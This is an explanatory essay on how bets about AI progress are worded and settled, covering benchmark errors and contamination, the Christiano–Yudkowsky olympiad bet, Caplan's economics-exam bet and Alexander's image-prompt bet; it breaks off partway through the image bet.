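Errors in a benchmark's answer key usually favour the bettor who predicted slower progress. If 10% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90%, and a model has to solve about 89% of the problems whose listed answers are right to score 80%. Once the publisher removes the faulty problems, solving 80% of the rest is enough, so the correction can change who wins the bet.

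One Manifold market is a bet on whether any AI will score above 80% on FrontierMath before January 2027. Its main rule refers to "the FrontierMath benchmark" and the best reported average accuracy, so traders could dispute which edition counts if the publisher corrects the questions. A clearer rule would name the edition and specify that if the publisher corrects it before the deadline, the score on the corrected questions counts. Both sides presumably want to bet on mathematical ability, so neither should object to this in advance, though they may well object once they know whom the correction helps.

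Organisers may also replace a benchmark with a harder one. ARC-AGI is a family of puzzles that require the solver to work out an unstated rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize foundation offers a large cash prize to whoever reaches 85% on it. When it emerged that the organisers might move to a harder set of puzzles and keep the 85% threshold, a trader on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* called this "really unfair" to people who had worked on the existing set, unless the fine print had warned them.

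A later Manifold market on the same prize allows for changes to the test. It accepts ARC-AGI-2 "or an officially designated successor", and if the organisers change the test or the threshold, it resolves on whether they pay the prize or make a binding commitment to pay it. That works for a bet on the prize, because a payment is easy to verify. In a bet on ability, the clause would be bad for the side betting on faster progress, because AI systems would have to pass whatever test the organisers thought of next. That side should insist on the edition that existed when they made the bet.

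### Contamination and retirement

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that test whether a model can fix real faults in existing software. For a long time, it was a standard benchmark for companies to cite when advertising their models' coding ability. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of that ability. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training and that many tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it since September 2026.

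That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set. If the tests reject every ordinary correct solution to those tasks, a perfect programmer who had not seen the accepted solutions would score around 84%. A model that had memorised them could score higher. Points above that level might therefore be better evidence of contamination than of skill, and a bet with a threshold of 90% would be close to a bet on memorisation.

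Barnett and Besiroglu included a clause against contamination, but it doesn't say who has to prove that contamination occurred. Companies rarely publish their training data, so neither side can usually prove whether the test questions were in it. A reader commenting on their post cited a paper as significant evidence that models had trained on MATH questions, because the models did worse when researchers changed the numbers. Another replied that changing the numbers often makes a problem harder for people too, and that the researchers hadn't tested people on the new versions. He added that when Scale, a data company, wrote new questions to match a different mathematics benchmark, GPT and Claude models did about as well on them as on the old ones.

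Both arguments are reasonable, so a bettor should avoid having to decide between them. One way is to use only questions written after the model's training ended, such as those from a new year's olympiad. Another is to require a hidden test set. ARC Prize says nobody can memorise the games in its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, because it holds some back. Failing that, the terms can name an arbiter and specify which side wins if the evidence is unclear. The Manifold market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* takes this approach and lets its creator exclude solutions that "seem heavily overfit" (too closely fitted to the test questions), which requires bettors to put a good deal of trust in the creator.

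A bet needs a clause covering what happens if the publisher withdraws the benchmark or labs stop reporting scores. The parties could void the bet, use the last published score, or pay someone to run the test on the best available model. Voiding the bet helps whoever was losing, even though it seems fair. Paying for a test run would have resolved the APPS milestone at modest cost.

### The test set-up

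To play a game or edit software, a model needs a program, called a harness, that shows it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The same model can score differently with different harnesses. For example, it might score 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models and 90% with one its maker designed to suit it.

A bettor who had picked that model to reach 85% would lose on the first harness and win on the second. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the other score may be closer to what a customer can get from the product. Bettors need to decide beforehand which of these they are arguing about. The clause should name the harness or allow any harness, and state who must run the test.

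The wording of a bet should also cover cost and tools, because "AI can solve 85% of ARC puzzles" means something very different when computing is limited to a set budget. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 exceeded 85% on the first version of ARC-AGI, but its computing cost was over the limit set in a market on Manifold. A cheaper run scored 83%. One trader admitted buying before reading the fine print. The official contest on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has even stricter limits. Each entry gets about $50 of computing and can't access models over the internet. Under those limits, the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

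The 2022 terms gave some protection here by ruling out calculators for MATH and repeated attempts for APPS. One reader thought the calculator rule pointless because a real AI would have access to one. But with the rule, both sides at least knew which score to look for, and the bet still measured reasoning, as intended.

### Besiroglu's bet with Mike Knoop

Besiroglu made another bet against Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles. Manifold listed it as a bet on "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis". The score is probably easier to agree on than the explanation for it. The bet was still open in February 2025, when traders gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning. Its exact terms are much less well documented than those of the 2022 bet, but Knoop's side of the underlying disagreement is on record.

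Deep learning trains a large network of adjustable numbers on examples until it gives good answers. Program synthesis searches for a program that does the task, such as a short list of steps that turns each example in an ARC puzzle into its solution. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone was not enough. They had some evidence, since GPT-4o, a leading language model that year, scored only 5% on the puzzles, while programs that tried huge numbers of combinations had reached up to 50% years earlier.

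Two months later, o3 got its high score. It was a language model that OpenAI had trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so a believer in deep learning could reasonably claim the score as a victory. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* credits OpenAI's new models with an ability that earlier ones lacked, the ability to recombine what they know into a new program for each task. ARC Prize had already described o1 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as moving beyond pure deep learning. Whether Knoop was right that deep learning needed help therefore depends on whether a reasoning model counts as program synthesis or as deep learning.

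Later entries blurred the supposed divide further, because the same method appeared on both sides of it. *ARC Prize 2025* identifies the main trend as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback and improves it for each puzzle. Some entrants did this by rewriting programs, and others by adjusting the numbers inside a very small network, with as few as 7 million parameters and no earlier training on other material.

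A bet between deep learning and program synthesis needs a definition that someone can check by looking at the system. For example, deep learning could win if a trained network writes the answer directly, and program synthesis if separate code generates candidate programs and tests them. The parties would also have to agree on how to count a model that searches within its own chain of reasoning. They might find that they disagree more about the meaning of "program synthesis" than about what AI will be able to do.

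## The bet on a mathematics olympiad gold medal

A mathematics olympiad sets new problems every year, so a bet on the next one largely avoids contamination, where an AI has already seen the problems in training. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2021 and 2022. Christiano ran a nonprofit that studied how to keep AI systems under control, and Yudkowsky had long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. They staked reputation instead of money. Each put a probability on an AI earning a gold medal by 2025, though neither committed to calling it likely. Whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened would gain credit as a forecaster.

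### The contest and the Grand Challenge

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each paper. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks nearly always require a complete proof. About half the contestants win medals, in a ratio of one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so roughly one contestant in twelve gets gold.

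The jury sets the medal cut-offs after marking. Gold required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A machine that either solves a problem completely or scores nothing on it must solve four problems when the gold cut-off is 28 or lower, and five when it is between 29 and 35. The difficulty of the bet therefore depended partly on how well the few hundred teenage contestants scored.

Daniel Selsam and other researchers had already proposed a version of the contest for machines, called the IMO Grand Challenge. Its draft rules were:

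- The AI receives each problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and must answer with a proof that Lean can verify within ten minutes.
- An incomplete proof earns nothing.
- The AI has four and a half hours for each set of three problems and can use any amount of computing, but not the internet.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

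In 2020 the organisers had no system that came close to winning gold. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Quanta Magazine (2020) that an entry that year would probably score zero. Selsam explained that a Go program looks for the best move, whereas in mathematics one first has to find the best game to play. The challenge never got much beyond a draft. Kevin Buzzard, a committee member, wrote in January 2023 that as far as he knew the challenge was not active, in *Current status*, a discussion that Lacker (2020) opened.

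### From an argument to two numbers

Christiano expected fairly steady AI progress that people could forecast by extending trends, while Yudkowsky expected important abilities to arrive in jumps that no one could forecast this way. In November 2021 Christiano pressed him for predictions, so that they would not both claim five years later that events had proved them right.

Yudkowsky thought a jump in theorem proving was possible. Christiano initially thought the IMO Grand Challenge was significantly more than five years away. He gave it about a 1% chance for 2024, and then less than 4% by the end of 2025. Metaculus put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%.

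Christiano, a former IMO contestant, then looked through ten past contests and imagined how a very good theorem prover would do. Gold looked out of reach in four and tough but possible in another four, and he could picture a machine winning it in the other two, 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold, and an AI would have several years to get an easy paper. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem on a paper at 4%.

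*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano) set out the final terms in February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that could solve some olympiad problems. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for other disagreements to bet on, without much success. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought Christiano should consider more likely than Yudkowsky did, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected only when the end looked close.

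The olympiad was therefore the disagreement that remained after a search, and it had not been central to the argument. Christiano later said his early numbers were too low partly because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that he disagreed with most. A bettor who lets an opponent choose the question is more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

### Loose ends in the wording

Yudkowsky objected to the open-source rule because a company might have a model that could win gold and decline to publish it. Christiano did not care about publication either, so they dropped the rule. They also let the AI write its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean.

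A real-money contract on the same event shows how much those two changes mattered. It named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a separate competition for AI systems, as the sources for settling it. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records 929 traders and a volume of about $1 million. Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent around the end of 2025, although two companies had announced gold-medal scores in July. In Thaman's (2025) thread *gdm claims gold medal*, some people wondered whether the Grand Challenge could relax its rules. Buzzard replied that the whole intention had been to promote open-source methods and machine-checked proofs.

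Christiano and Yudkowsky were less careful about the date. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, perhaps shown on past problems that the AI had not seen. Christiano's version required an AI built before an olympiad to win gold at that olympiad. An AI finished in October 2025 that did well on the July problems could have met Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

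The discrepancy caused an argument on Manifold's market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One trader wanted someone to test OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 paper, and thought the result should count if the model had never seen the paper. Eric Neyman, who bet 10,000 units of play money on No after the exchange began, answered that the model had not existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano eventually sided with Neyman and said he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. He later added that he would have given 10% instead of 8% if the AI could have attempted the 2025 paper at any time until the end of the year.

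The forecast about the hardest problem also needed a way to identify that problem. Christiano would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems but thought it better to commit to a procedure in advance. Problems 3 and 6 come last on their exam papers and are usually the hardest. His rule selects problem 6 by default. It selects problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

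Readers disagreed about which of Christiano's two forecasts was too low. One thought a machine was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because a problem that defeats students can be routine for a computer. For example, the right program might solve problem 3 from 2005 in one line. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much more likely. He pointed out that algebra software could work through two geometry problems for 14 points, and that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 without any of the ability needed for problem 6. Christiano accepted that both events were noisy tests of his view that machines would struggle with hard problems that fit no standard method.

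### What would count in 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted much more detailed terms on Manifold. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. As in the Grand Challenge, the terms allowed no partial credit. An AI could generate many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit for each problem.

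He would let companies grade their own results if the conclusion looked defensible, and he did not want to argue over six points versus seven. If real doubt remained, he would settle the bet using his own estimate of the chance that the proofs would have earned full marks. He would be pessimistic about proofs too long for any human contestant to have produced.

The time limit required more detail because a company might report how long each solution took without mentioning its failed attempts. Suppose an AI solves problem 4 almost at once and one other problem from the same day in two hours. Christiano would assume it had split the four and a half hours equally between the other two problems, 2¼ hours each, so he would count the second solution, but not if it had taken three hours. If nobody disclosed the running time and the system seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he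 would assume it had gone over the limit.

Christiano also had to define "built before the IMO". The software and computers had to exist before the contest, and someone had to have chosen the settings by then. A company could not run a hundred systems for four and a half hours each and announce whichever one won, although it could divide its computers among a hundred methods within a single attempt. It also could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. Christiano would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, but would be more suspicious of later attempts.

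However, a hundred companies with their own computers could each make an attempt, and one success would settle the bet. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one gold would be 40%. In Lacker's thread, Joseph Myers had suggested a stricter rule for the Grand Challenge, which would require entrants to announce beforehand that they were taking part so that they could not keep quiet about failures. Christiano did not need that rule because he was betting on whether any AI could win gold, but it is needed to find out how reliably AI can do so.

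### July 2025

OpenAI announced on July 19 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. The announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently for OpenAI and agreed on a total of 35 points. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35.

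Both systems had therefore reached the cut-off exactly, and under a rule of no partial credit they would have missed the medal if they had failed one more problem. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold. They had also taken up to three days on some problems, so one more point would not have won Yudkowsky the bet.

Because Google's proofs were officially graded, nobody had to rely on OpenAI's marks. The companies' accounts of how they had run their systems were harder to check. The mathematician Terence Tao said he would not comment on results if the companies had not disclosed their methods in advance. He pointed out that a team that might miss bronze under normal rules could win gold with extra time, hints, or a choice among several contestants' answers. Google had given its model general advice on olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to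 earlier ones. Christiano's terms allowed that kind of preparation, and students prepare in much the same way.

Yudkowsky won on gold, but the event in Christiano's other forecast, an AI solving the hardest problem, did not happen. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists 2025's problem 6 as combinatorics and problem 3 as number theory, so the rule selects problem 6, which neither company solved. In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 that year but not problem 3, and they took too long for the attempt to count anyway.

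### The market and two other wagers

Manifold's traders were much more optimistic than either bettor. Soon after Christiano published the terms, one trader bought enough No shares to push the price from 58% to 40%. The price rose after DeepMind's silver-medal score in 2024 and was above 80% at one point in 2025. By July 12, three days before the contest, it had fallen to 45%. One reason for doubt, which a trader raised on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a related market about the 2025 contest alone, was that leading language models scored below 5% on the American olympiad. Another trader attributed the low scores to training on short-answer problems, which had taught the models little about writing proofs.

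The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market later resolved to Yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Some saved copies of the market page have "N/A", Manifold's term for a cancelled market, but this refers to a parallel version in which people could trade for cash prizes. A copy from February 2025 shows that version already marked as resolved on December 9, so Manifold had cancelled it in December 2024, seven months before there was any result.

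A LessWrong user, azsantosk, had meanwhile made a simpler bet on the same medal. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, posted in May 2023, describes a wager with Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute. The bet was at even odds, so it favored azsantosk only if the chance of an AI gold was above 50%. The terms followed a Metaculus question that accepted only the most recent olympiad, but dropped its open-source condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would decide any dispute. One reader wanted to exclude systems trained on old contest problems, but the reply was that students train on them too. The golds of July 2025 meet the terms whether "by 2026" means before the year starts or before it ends.

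The real-money contract also returned for 2026, with the same two sources to settle it. Yes shares cost 82 cents in June 2026, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, though only 99 people had traded. That price is surprising after what happened to the 2025 contract, because another gold for a private model writing in English would leave Yes holders with the same problem. The buyers were presumably counting on an open-source winner or a more generous reading of the rules. The 2026 olympiad came too late to affect the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

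### One bit of credit

Christiano proposed to keep score in bits, using the base-2 log score. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold | 8% | 16% | |
| Log score if AI wins gold | −3.64 | −2.64 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| Log score if it does not | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0.13 bit to Christiano |

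The credit for a success is $\log_2(16/8) = 1$. The credit for a failure is only $\log_2(92/84) \approx 0.13$, because 92% and 84% are nearly the same forecast. Each man's expected gain is zero if the chance of gold is about 11.6%.

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number if he wanted more credit for a success. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have stood to gain 2 bits or lose 0.44. He stayed at 16%, which beat Christiano's estimate but still gave an 84% chance to something that did not happen. A reader who posted an estimate of 30% under the announcement scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky and 1.9 better than Christiano.

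The wording also affected the score by a fraction of a bit. If they had agreed on the looser deadline, for which Christiano would have said 10%, Yudkowsky would have gained only 0.68 bits. Neither scores on the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. If he had said 12% against Christiano's 4%, Christiano would have gained about 0.13 bits.

Someone who started out trusting Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, and who takes the arithmetic literally, would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after one bit of evidence in his favor. Christiano originally wrote that people should do this. When a reader objected that a change of about 5% would be more sensible, he largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours' thought by him and Yudkowsky about olympiad problems, so it was poor evidence about whose general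 picture of AI was right. He would have liked a larger set of bets, since a single result of this size can easily be luck.

### What the gold medals showed

Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude from a gold medal, which few bettors do. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden leap to overwhelming ability, from 30% to about 50%. He would also suspect that his forecasts in general were too confident.

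These figures imply that he thought gold by 2025 was twice as likely in a world heading for transformative AI by 2040 as in one that was not. With an overall chance of 8%, that means

$$P(\text{gold} \mid \text{transformative AI}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.08}{0.25} = 12.8\%,$$

against 6.4% otherwise. If no AI had won gold, his 25% should have fallen only to about 24%. Christiano could learn a good deal from losing this bet and almost nothing from winning it.

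He said a gold medal would be a weak test of whether trends are a good guide, because he had never worked on theorem proving and the field had no real trend to extend. Companies had also invested little in it, so a jump there would not contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields. Winning gold without solving the hardest problem, as happened, would shift his views in the same direction, but by less.

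The route to gold differed from the one Christiano had thought most likely. In 2022 he was mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win gold on an easy paper with a cut-off of 28 or less. DeepMind's 2024 result, with its machine-checked proofs, was close to this. The 2025 winners were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, in a year when gold required five solutions. Selsam had anticipated this in January 2023, when he called formal proof the underdog because it needed a great deal of human work while language models kept improving as companies made them bigger. Christiano's doubts about hard combinatorics held up better, since that was the one kind of problem that neither company's model solved.

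Epoch AI argued that the 2025 contest revealed little about new abilities because of an unlucky set of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. A normal paper has two hard problems, but this one had nothing between medium and brutal. Google had already reported in May that its model could solve an American olympiad problem rated 30, and its specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest therefore didn't test whether the new models could match those earlier results.

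The models' proofs did not look especially creative either. On problem 1, a person can notice that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, which reduces the general case to a small one in about a sentence. The models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. For problem 3, trying the obvious substitutions was enough. No model found even the correct final answer to problem 6. Epoch did see an advance in reliability. The models submitted one proof per problem, and their proofs for the five problems they solved had no logical gaps, although no automatic check can catch errors in proofs written in ordinary prose.

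This is a good argument about the months before July 2025, when language models were already close to gold, but the bet covered a longer period. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance of gold at 8%, and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments) also thought it unlikely. Even five fairly easy olympiad problems were well beyond the systems of that time. Shortly before the contest, Christiano judged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. When the market resolved, one reader of his post said they had lost track of the two views of AI that the bet was supposed to compare.

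## Bets graded by a person: exam answers and generated pictures

Trained markers rarely disagree much about an olympiad proof, but people can disagree a good deal about a short essay on the minimum wage, or about whether a painted basketball is red or orange. Two bets from 2022 and 2023 depend on judgements like the last two. Bryan Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett is about economics exams that Caplan marks himself. The other, between blogger Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor, was about whether an AI could draw five odd scenes. Alexander announced after three months that he had won, but the agreed judge did not confirm a win until almost three years later.

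### The D that started the exam bet

Caplan's friends praised ChatGPT highly at the end of 2022, and Alex Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tried it on his latest midterm in labor economics. He expected a C−, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without understanding them, but he reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it scored only 31 out of 100. He conceded that he had not marked the exam blind and that readers might suspect him of bias.

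He argued from a base rate, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. A reader replied that someone who follows this rule will be right 95% of the time and will miss every technology that matters until it is obvious to everyone. Barnett thought the D was impressive, since ten years earlier a computer could hardly have written a coherent answer. He was now betting on faster AI progress, though nine months earlier he had offered to bet on slower progress.

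To win, Barnett needs A's on at least five of the six latest midterms by January 2029, and Caplan counts an A− as an A. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, the friend whose claim prompted the test. Tabarrok can't raise a mark, but he can replace the whole exam with the next most recent one. If he replaces more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

Using the latest exams guards well against contamination, because Caplan may write them after the model has finished training. The replacement exams are older, and he has already published at least two of his midterms with model answers. A successful appeal could therefore help Barnett twice, by removing a bad grade and by adding an exam that was in the AI's training data.

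### GPT-4's two A's

In March 2023 a reader, Collin Gray, gave the same exam to GPT-4. Caplan awarded it 73 points, which would have been the fourth-highest score in his class. He wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029.

Those expectations explain why he had been happy to bet at even odds. If an AI has probability $p$ of earning an A on each exam, independently, its chance of at least five A's in six is

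$$p^6+6p^5(1-p).$$

An even mix of A's and B's means $p=0.5$, which gives Barnett only an 11% chance of winning. GPT-4's single exam almost exactly reversed Caplan's odds. He then put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which is roughly what the formula gives him if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

Caplan had posted the answers in January, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. To check, he gave it a midterm from a new course that had no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (April 3, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, when 50 was enough for an A. The result convinced Caplan, who compared himself to doubting Thomas.

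Barnett had separately run GPT-4 on the first exam and marked it himself. Breaking down the scores shows how much depends on the marker:

| Part of the first exam | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six true-or-false questions with explanations (60) | 18 | 41 | 49 |
| Minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and trade (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
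| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

Caplan and Barnett graded different runs of GPT-4, but the answers to the two long questions were very similar. On the minimum wage, both runs mistakenly suggested that demand for low-skilled workers might rise. A lower wage floor leads employers to hire more people without changing the demand curve. Caplan took off three points for this mistake, while Barnett gave his version 8 out of 20. On trade, both runs used nearly the same numerical example, and Caplan gave 15 points while Barnett gave 9. The totals are close only because Barnett was more generous on the short questions.

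Neither Barnett nor Caplan seems to have marked to help himself win the bet. Barnett, who would profit from high marks, marked the long questions much more harshly than Caplan did, though he was deliberately imitating what he called Caplan's nitpicky style. Caplan gave the AI two A's despite having bet against it. This is reassuring about Caplan, but less reassuring about letting a bettor do the marking, because neither exam decided the bet and he lost no money by giving an A in March 2023. He could remove most of the remaining doubt in 2029 by having someone type out his students' answers and mix in the AI's before he marks them.

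Readers complained instead that the exam depended too much on Caplan's own views. GPT-4's lowest mark on the new exam, 10 out of 15, came on a question about universal basic income. Caplan took off points partly because the answer didn't say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince the policy's supporters that it was misguided. One reader called this docking points for disagreeing with Caplan's politics. Other questions asked what Caplan had argued in his essays, and a student who had taken the course would have known what he was looking for.

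This could make the exams harder for an AI than ordinary economics exams, as a reader of Bet On It predicted. But another reader asked whether Barnett could train an AI on Caplan's lectures and old midterms, and the published terms don't forbid that or telling the model whose exam it is taking. An AI that wins with this help will have shown that it can answer as Caplan would, but not necessarily that it is good at economics.

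### Four points out of ninety

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, tested the same models in the same week and got very different results. He used nine questions, worth ten points each, from recent final exams in a second-year course. ChatGPT scored zero, and Landsburg wrote in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), on his blog The Big Questions, that he was surprised it got nothing right. A day later, he reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 90. Caplan had recently given GPT-4 full marks on a question about what Landsburg thought of immigration.

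Landsburg's questions are short puzzles in which the obvious calculation gives the wrong answer. In one, 100 identical people queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price, and the government gives everyone in the queue a free coffee. Each coffee costs $1 to provide, but the people value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted $75 from $100 and put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer is the full $100, because free coffee attracts more people and the queue grows until the extra waiting cancels out the value of the coffee.

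He also gave much less partial credit. On one question he called GPT-4's calculation of an amusement park's profit "fine" but gave nothing for it, because students should be able to do that before they start the course. Caplan had given ChatGPT two points out of ten on a question it got wrong, because it had restated the idea in the question. Landsburg doesn't report how his own students did on the nine questions, so it's hard to convert 4 out of 90 into a letter grade. Even so, if Barnett had bet on Landsburg's exams, he would have seemed likely to lose as of that April.

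Landsburg's answer key had problems too. One question asks how many of a town's 20 families will leave if its grocery stores merge into a monopoly. His answer was four, but readers found that he had used the wrong monopoly price, $4 a pound instead of $7.50. At $7.50, each family loses about $45 a month on groceries. None would pay more than $25 a month in rent to live in the town, so by Landsburg's own reasoning they should all leave. He replied that he never penalises students for arithmetic, and that GPT-4 had missed the economics. His criticism of GPT-4 was fair, since it had the monopoly charging the competitive price. But if a bet had depended on a few marks, someone would have needed to check the key.

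Readers also disputed a question about whether oil companies are more likely to be colluding if demand for gasoline is inelastic, meaning that buyers hardly cut back when the price rises. GPT-4 said yes and got zero, because companies that colluded successfully would already have raised the price until buyers did cut back. A reader suggested that colluding companies might hold the price down to avoid attracting the antitrust authorities. Landsburg said he would have been delighted to see that argument in a student's answer.

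### Still no settlement

In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan calls a loss "a reasonable forecast" and says he is hoping to get lucky. By then he had won all 23 of his settled bets. GPT-4 had taken only two exams, and Barnett had not chosen it as his entrant, although the interviewer suggested that an AI had already earned the five A's.

Caplan nevertheless declined to concede, although in March 2023 Barnett had conceded his own bet on slower progress. One difference is that Caplan already had Barnett's money, so waiting cost him nothing. He remarked that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. A reader of Bet On It pointed out that the terms already allowed for expected inflation, but Caplan would still gain if prices rose faster than the two men had expected.

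Neither man appears to have announced a settlement since, and the deadline is more than two years away. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* lists a market on the bet among its related questions. In July 2025 that market was still open and gave Caplan a 7% chance. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020), which covers all his bets, was at one point January 2025.

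The main risk for Barnett is inconsistency, since two B's would lose him the bet. Law professors at the University of Maryland have run a similar test, marking an AI's final exams on the same curve as their students'. Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) report in *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* that OpenAI's o3 got grades from A+ down to B in 2025, though they thought two of its lowest grades had easily fixed causes. They repeated the test in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. The scale has little room above an A+, so the lack of clear improvement may reflect the scale more than the models. The results do suggest that a strong model can still get an occasional B.

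Caplan told the Guardian that the economic effects of AI would be larger and come sooner than he had thought. But he had expected so little that they could be ten times as large as he expected and still not be huge. He noted that telephones took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe. When the bet began, one of his readers had objected that passing exams has no economic value except to students who want to cheat. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) agrees that AI has developed faster than most people expected, but bets that it won't wipe out humanity.

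### Five pictures

Caplan had also tried DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and found that it couldn't draw simple panels for his next graphic novel. Alexander had a similar problem with DALL-E 2 in June 2022. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, most of the pieces appeared, but in the wrong arrangement. The missing ability is compositionality, which here means putting the parts of a description together correctly.

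Alexander predicted that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, probably within a few months. Vitor thought that a solution would require an internal model of the world, and that the problem was "AI-complete", or roughly as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. They bet $100 on these five scenes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

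1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox, and the fox is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

On June 1, 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten pictures for each. He would win if at least three prompts each produced a picture that was correct "in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Some models refused to draw people, so the two men agreed to accept robots instead.

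Allowing ten attempts at each prompt makes it much easier to produce a picture that is right in "every particular". The llama prompt has about six particulars: the style, the child, the llama, the bell, its position and the desert. Suppose a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. Only 12% of its pictures will be completely right, but it has a 71% chance of producing at least one such picture in ten attempts. If the other prompts are equally hard, it has an 85% chance of getting at least three of the five right and winning the bet. Real models tended to repeat their mistakes, such as putting the lipstick on the astronaut, so their chances would have been lower.

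### The llama's bell and the red basketball

Three months later, Alexander persuaded Google to run the prompts through Imagen, an image model Google had announced before the bet began. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he judges that Imagen got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right, and claims victory. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right. It got a third right only on its eleventh picture, which didn't count because the limit was ten.

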